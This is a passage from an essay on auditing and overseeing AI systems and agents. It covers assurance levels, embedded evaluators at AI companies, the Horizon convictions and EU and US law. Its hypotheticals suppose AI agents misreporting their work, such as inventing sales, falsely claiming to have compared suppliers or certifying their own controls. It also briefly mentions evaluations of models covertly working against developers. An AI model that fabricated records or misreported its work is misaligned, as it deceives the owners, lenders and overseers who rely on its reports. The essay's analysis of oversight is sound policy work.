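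Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as the minimum for advanced AI, and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the limited level, auditors accept much of what the company tells them without checking it. A typical conclusion is that they found no evidence of a particular danger in three weeks of testing. At the moderate level, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one the company has released.

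The same distinction would help the coffee shop's lender. An accountant who has read the agent's reports and asked it some questions has given something like limited assurance, while one who has also obtained records from the bank and the suppliers and interviewed the staff has done much more. Both might write that they "found no problems", so the lender should ask which problems each accountant's checks could have detected.

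The proposal also calls for auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, such as which model the company uses. A finding would lapse once any of its assumptions was no longer true.

The proposal's rules on independence become stricter at each level of assurance. Auditors who give limited assurance must disclose conflicts of interest. For moderate assurance, they also need income from other sources and a waiting period between working for an AI company and auditing one. The requirement that someone other than the audited company pay starts only at the high level.

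The results from Gujarat are a reason to introduce that last rule earlier. Auditors there took simple instrument readings, yet most of the factories that broke the limit still got a clean report. A three-week test of an AI system leaves far more room for a favourable judgement. But few organisations can audit advanced AI, and a payment rule without another source of money might mean no audits. The proposal also recommends a body to audit the auditors, modelled on America's PCAOB. Such a body could do some of what back-checks did in Gujarat.

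The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which sell or provide evaluations of AI models or could expect to do more of them if companies adopted it. The case for a larger auditing industry therefore comes partly from people who would work in it, though that is no reason to dismiss the proposal.

### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, where they could follow the development of its models instead of testing each one shortly before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same, with "employee-like access". That month, both companies took part in a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside evaluation.

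The promises left open who would control the reports. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their main findings without editorial control by the company. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people with knowledge of the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of them said Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

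Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It said it kept the right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learnt how its models worked. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it removed confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major cuts.

The companies have reason to worry about leaks. An evaluator who sees how one laboratory trains its models could take valuable knowledge to a rival, and METR disclosed two security incidents in August, though it believes the intruders reached nothing sensitive. But to judge the risk, outsiders often need the details a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model. Reuters reports that the negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. This might prevent leaks, but it could also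 discourage staff from saying anything critical.

Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Anthropic has said that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled. It is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

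OpenAI did not name its assessors until 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on accounts of the assessors' work and its limits in Mother Jones and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can withhold information on several grounds and selects the staff whom assessors may interview |
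| METR | The behaviour and monitoring of models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct faults | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish what it discovers |

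Goodfire's work sounds closer to technical help than to an audit. Apollo Research has the most detailed public terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking at training, testing and internal use. Apollo and OpenAI have often worked together, including on Højmark and colleagues' study of how o3 responded to its grader. Apollo therefore knows what to look for, but it is also assessing a regular research partner.

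Many researchers told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the program falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to have real permission to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

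OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This helps an assessor who knows whom to ask for, but is less useful for discovering a problem that only one engineer has noticed.

Employees may also hesitate to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If so, an assessor could be allowed to interview employees and still learn little.

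Of the four levels, moderate assurance is the closest match for Apollo's four months with training data and unreleased models, although that level assumes interviews across several departments. Only the high level includes access to internal messages, so Altman's promise, taken literally, would have gone beyond the near-term goal set by Brundage and colleagues. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being legally required to, but concludes that the company has not kept the promise.

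Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which doesn't require OpenAI to reveal trade secrets. If OpenAI withholds a set of training records, Apollo can tell readers that it did not see them. The coffee shop's lender could ask for the same term in the accountant's contract, so that the accountant notes any missing bank statement in the report.

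## What the law requires

British courts have convicted innocent people because an organisation's software wrongly showed that money was missing. Self-employed sub-postmasters run many of the Post Office's branches. From 1999 they used Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu that calculated how much cash each branch should hold. When a branch held less, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to explain the shortfall or repay it, but some shortfalls came from faults in Horizon. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on evidence from the system, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

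The Post Office relied on figures from its Horizon software and brought many of the prosecutions itself. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office knew that Horizon had bugs a sub-postmaster would not notice, but did not tell the people it prosecuted. Those who blamed the software therefore lacked the evidence to prove it was at fault.

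### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer was working properly before a court could accept a statement it had produced. Critics objected that a prosecution could fail just because the evidence did not meet technical requirements. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. The Post Office had argued for the change and, as Law Gazette describes it, got its way.

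Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Paul Marshall, cited in Solicitors Journal, argues that the Law Commission relied on the false beliefs that the person using a computer can see most of its errors and causes most of them. Sub-postmasters could not see Horizon's errors and had not caused them.

A group of sub-postmasters proved in court in 2019 that Horizon was unreliable. Judges began to overturn the convictions in 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in May 2024.

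Reform of the presumption has been slower. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) opened a 12-week call for evidence on 21 January 2025. Solicitors Journal was still calling for urgent reform after the Horizon inquiry published the first volume of its final report that July.

In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice said that many prosecutions now include digital evidence, and that having to prove every device worked could delay them. It suggested that a new rule might distinguish ordinary digital material, such as text messages, from evidence that software generates. It also blamed the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a new rule could not prevent. That is partly right, but if the Post Office had been required to show that Horizon worked, it would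 have had to either reveal the bugs or mislead the court about them.

Jo Hamilton, a former sub-postmaster whose conviction the courts overturned, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution, not the accused, should have to prove that the computer was working (*Government calls for expert views on computer evidence*). Probable Futures, an academic project, also proposed moving the burden of proof to the prosecution. It suggested a different level of scrutiny for each of three groups: complex systems that deal in probabilities, partly automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. An AI agent would presumably belong in the first group.

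The Post Office still has a role in appeals against some older convictions. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that in June 2026 the Post Office was opposing appeals by people who had used Capture, the accounting software that preceded Horizon. It argued that the convictions might not depend on Capture and there was other evidence. The independent body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice had concluded that the convictions were unsafe. The chair of the official advisory board on compensation called the Post Office's conflict of interest "blatant".

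A worker in an AI-run shop could face a similar problem. Suppose the coffee shop's agent reports that £900 has gone missing during one barista's shifts, and the police charge the barista. The prosecution could rely on the till's records without first proving that the software worked. The barista would need evidence of a fault, but the owner has the logs that might show one.

The presumption is an even worse fit for the agent's report. A language model can write a false sentence while the computer it runs on works as intended, so proof that nothing malfunctioned would not show that the sentence was true. Solicitors Journal gives misinformation from generative AI as another reason to change the law.

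### Logs and human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains detailed duties on logs and human oversight, but they do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act, postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing AI systems were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the "high-risk" uses listed in the act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

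Annex III includes systems for hiring people, monitoring their work and deciding whether to promote or dismiss them. An agent like Mona, which hired and manages two baristas at the café in Stockholm, would probably be covered. An agent that only orders coffee beans and issues refunds probably would not be, regardless of how much money it handles.

A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030. For example, a café could install an AI manager in November 2027 and initially avoid the duties. If it later moved the agent to a new model, a regulator would have to decide whether that change was significant.

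The European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people recognise when the system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, and help its provider and the business using it monitor how it works. But the AI Act allows the system's own software to write the whole log. Zhao and colleagues note that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

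Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep any logs under its control for at least six months. EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces this duty from the act's text as of July 2026. Article 26 sets the same minimum for logs controlled by the deployer, the business using the system. Other laws may require longer. Unless they do, if the café dismissed a barista in January, it might lawfully have deleted the log by the time the barista's claim reached a court in October.

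Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although awareness alone did not make volunteers reliable in the experiment by Dai and colleagues.

The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) lets the deployer choose the overseer. That person needs competence, training, authority and support, but does not have to be independent, so the café's owner could appoint an employee whose pay and job the owner controls. The act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and that rule has exceptions.

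An inspector could easily check whether the café had appointed an overseer, but not whether that person's oversight worked. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues more generally that standards and thresholds can cover documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy, whereas effective oversight is much harder to test. An inspector could plant a few errors in the agent's reports and count how many the overseer catches, but the act does not require such a test.

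Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider has to assess whether it complies. For nearly all the uses in Annex III, including employment, the provider does this without an outside assessor. Biometric systems are the only group from that annex on the amendment's list of systems that outside assessors can seek approval to assess.

The EU's AI Office, a public regulator, can conduct a more independent review of the systems it supervises directly. It can inspect premises, order a company to preserve documents and appoint outside auditors. A company that gives it false or incomplete information risks a fine. These powers could have helped the investigators at OpenAI, who depended on the company's consent. But the AI Office decides whether to use them, so they do not guarantee that anyone will review a particular system.

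### Workers with a software manager

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gives people more ways to challenge decisions made by software that manages them. It covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Food delivery and taxi apps are the best-known examples. The directive would not normally cover an AI-run café with two employees.

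Suppose a delivery app's software recommends suspending a courier because a customer reported that an order never arrived. A person has to make the decision to suspend. The courier is entitled to written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and to speak to someone at the company who has the training and authority to discuss the case. If the courier asks for a review, the company has two weeks to give a precise written reply. If the suspension infringed the courier's rights, the company has to correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation.

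The directive requires a human to decide whether to suspend a courier, but it does not set a minimum amount of evidence or time for that decision. The person could therefore approve the software's recommendation in four seconds.

The company also has to evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. Its own staff carry out the evaluation and must have the authority to override the software. The company may not dismiss or punish them for doing this work, a protection that Article 26 of the AI Act does not give a deployer's overseers. This removes one threat to the staff's independence, but the company still chooses and pays them.

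Workers' representatives can also bring in an expert of their choice when the company plans to introduce an automated system or change one substantially. If the company has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's reasonable expenses. Unlike the factories in Gujarat under the old rules, the company does not choose the expert it pays, so an expert who wants more work has less reason to please it. The right covers plans for the system but not a review of each suspension.

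Nearly all the evidence still comes from the company. A courier can obtain a copy of the personal data that the app collected, including ratings, but the copy will repeat any error in the company's record, such as wrongly placing the courier two streets from the customer's home. A location history recorded on the courier's phone by another company's software could serve as a second record.

If the dispute goes to court, a judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. This would address one of the problems in the Horizon cases, in which defendants did not learn about the bugs, but it would not help if the company had never recorded the event in question. Data-protection authorities enforce the rules on automated management, and the maximum fines are the same as for serious breaches of the EU's main privacy law.

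Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 met the deadline, as Stawiska reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had already met parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

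Eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft law by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026). The European Commission can take late states to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for delays with a directive on whistleblowers. Some governments may be waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the rules, as employers' groups have asked. Workers normally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until it becomes national law, so most of the EU's estimated 43 million platform workers may have to wait for these protections.

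### Audits of AI developers

Some American lawmakers have focused on the companies that build AI. Illinois SB 315 requires large AI developers to undergo annual audits by independent reviewers from outside the company from 2028, which the EU's rules on employment systems do not require.

As with the pollution audits in Gujarat, how much this achieves will depend on who chooses the auditors, what they can examine and whether anyone checks their work. A developer can also prepare for an annual audit because it knows when the audit is due, so auditors would learn more if they could choose records from any point in the year.

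Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with the reviewers themselves. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have used a certificate as a defence if sued over harm the model had caused. This would have given them a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier if there were several, so the state would have had to compare the certifiers' decisions or repeat some of their tests.

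AB 1405, as introduced, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. The register could help a customer discover that an auditor had a history of complaints, but it would not by itself require any developer or shop to commission an audit.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. President Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, so the accord itself does not make it illegal for a company to dismiss an auditor who raised difficult questions.

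### What company officers certify

Listed companies in the United States must already, by law, maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board audit committee. Congress imposed much of this in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

Under section 302, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must sign a certificate with each annual and quarterly report. It states that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue or misleading statement about anything material and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. Section 906, a separate criminal provision, allows up to 10 years in prison for officers who certify a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements, and up to 20 if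 they do so wilfully.

The law does not require the officers to prepare the accounts themselves. They have always depended on staff for this, and an AI agent can do the same work. But the agent can't take over the certificate, because that duty belongs to the officers.

Suppose AI agents run a listed retailer's finance department, and one of them invents $3 million of sales. The chief financial officer reads the accounts, finds nothing odd and signs a statement vouching for them. That statement may have been honest, because the officer did not know about the false sales. An officer who deliberately avoided finding out would have more trouble arguing that the statement was honest.

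In the certificate, the officers also accept responsibility for the company's controls. They state that they have designed the controls so that material information reaches the people in charge, and have recently evaluated whether the controls work. In the example, the chief financial officer would need a reason to believe that the controls could catch invented sales. A message from the finance agent that "all controls are effective" would be a poor reason, because the agent would be reporting on itself. Better reasons would include a reconciliation with the bank's records that the agent could not edit, and a test in which someone planted false sales to see if the controls caught them.

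Section 302 also requires the officers to tell the outside auditor and the board's audit committee about any fraud by managers, or by other employees with a significant role in the controls. An AI agent is not an employee in the ordinary sense, so it is unclear whether false entries made by an agent alone would count as such fraud. The officers would probably still have to report the incident, because they must also disclose serious weaknesses in the controls.

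The rules for the outside auditor go further than those for an overseer under the AI Act. The company pays for the audit, but an audit committee, whose members must be independent of management, appoints the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work. An audit firm may not keep the books of a company it audits, and by the same reasoning it should not supply the agent that writes the accounts. The partner in charge has to change after five years. At larger listed companies, the auditor also has to give an opinion on the controls over financial reporting.

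These protections are for investors, so they do not cover a private business like the coffee shop. In Britain, even a small company's directors must keep adequate accounting records and approve its annual accounts, but a company of the shop's size normally does not need an audit.

### What the duties leave out

| Rule | Who writes most of the record | Who reviews it | Whether the reviewer has to be independent |
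|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | The AI system's own software | People whom the deployer appoints | No |
| Platform Work Directive | The platform | The platform's staff, with workers' representatives involved | No, but the platform may not punish staff for the work |
| Illinois SB 315 | The AI developer | An outside auditor | Yes |
| White House accord | The AI developer | An external auditor | The accord creates no legal duty |
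| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | The company | Its officers and an outside auditor | Yes for the outside auditor |

None of these rules gives the coffee shop's owner a general right to a second record of what the agent did. The AI Act comes closest to addressing agents' logs, but a business could meet its logging duty with a log written entirely by the harness. Lawmakers could require businesses to identify an outside record of their most consequential actions, such as a bank's list of payments, and compare it with the agent's log. This would cost little where the outside record already exists.

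An audit of an AI developer also doesn't replace an audit of a business that uses its model. Suppose an auditor in Illinois examines the company that built the coffee shop's model and finds nothing wrong. The auditor has not looked at the shop's bank account, harness or instructions to the agent, and the agent could still falsely claim the next Monday that it compared three suppliers. A lender who accepted the developer's audit as evidence about the shop would be relying on checks the auditor did not make.

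The rules also differ on who has to prove what when someone disputes a record. Under the Platform Work Directive, if a worker shows facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for using their rights, the platform has to prove it had another reason. The English presumption about computers instead favours the party relying on the machine, even when that party holds the evidence of the machine's faults. Unless the law changes, a barista prosecuted on the basis of an AI-run shop's till records may have to find a fault in software they have never been allowed to inspect.
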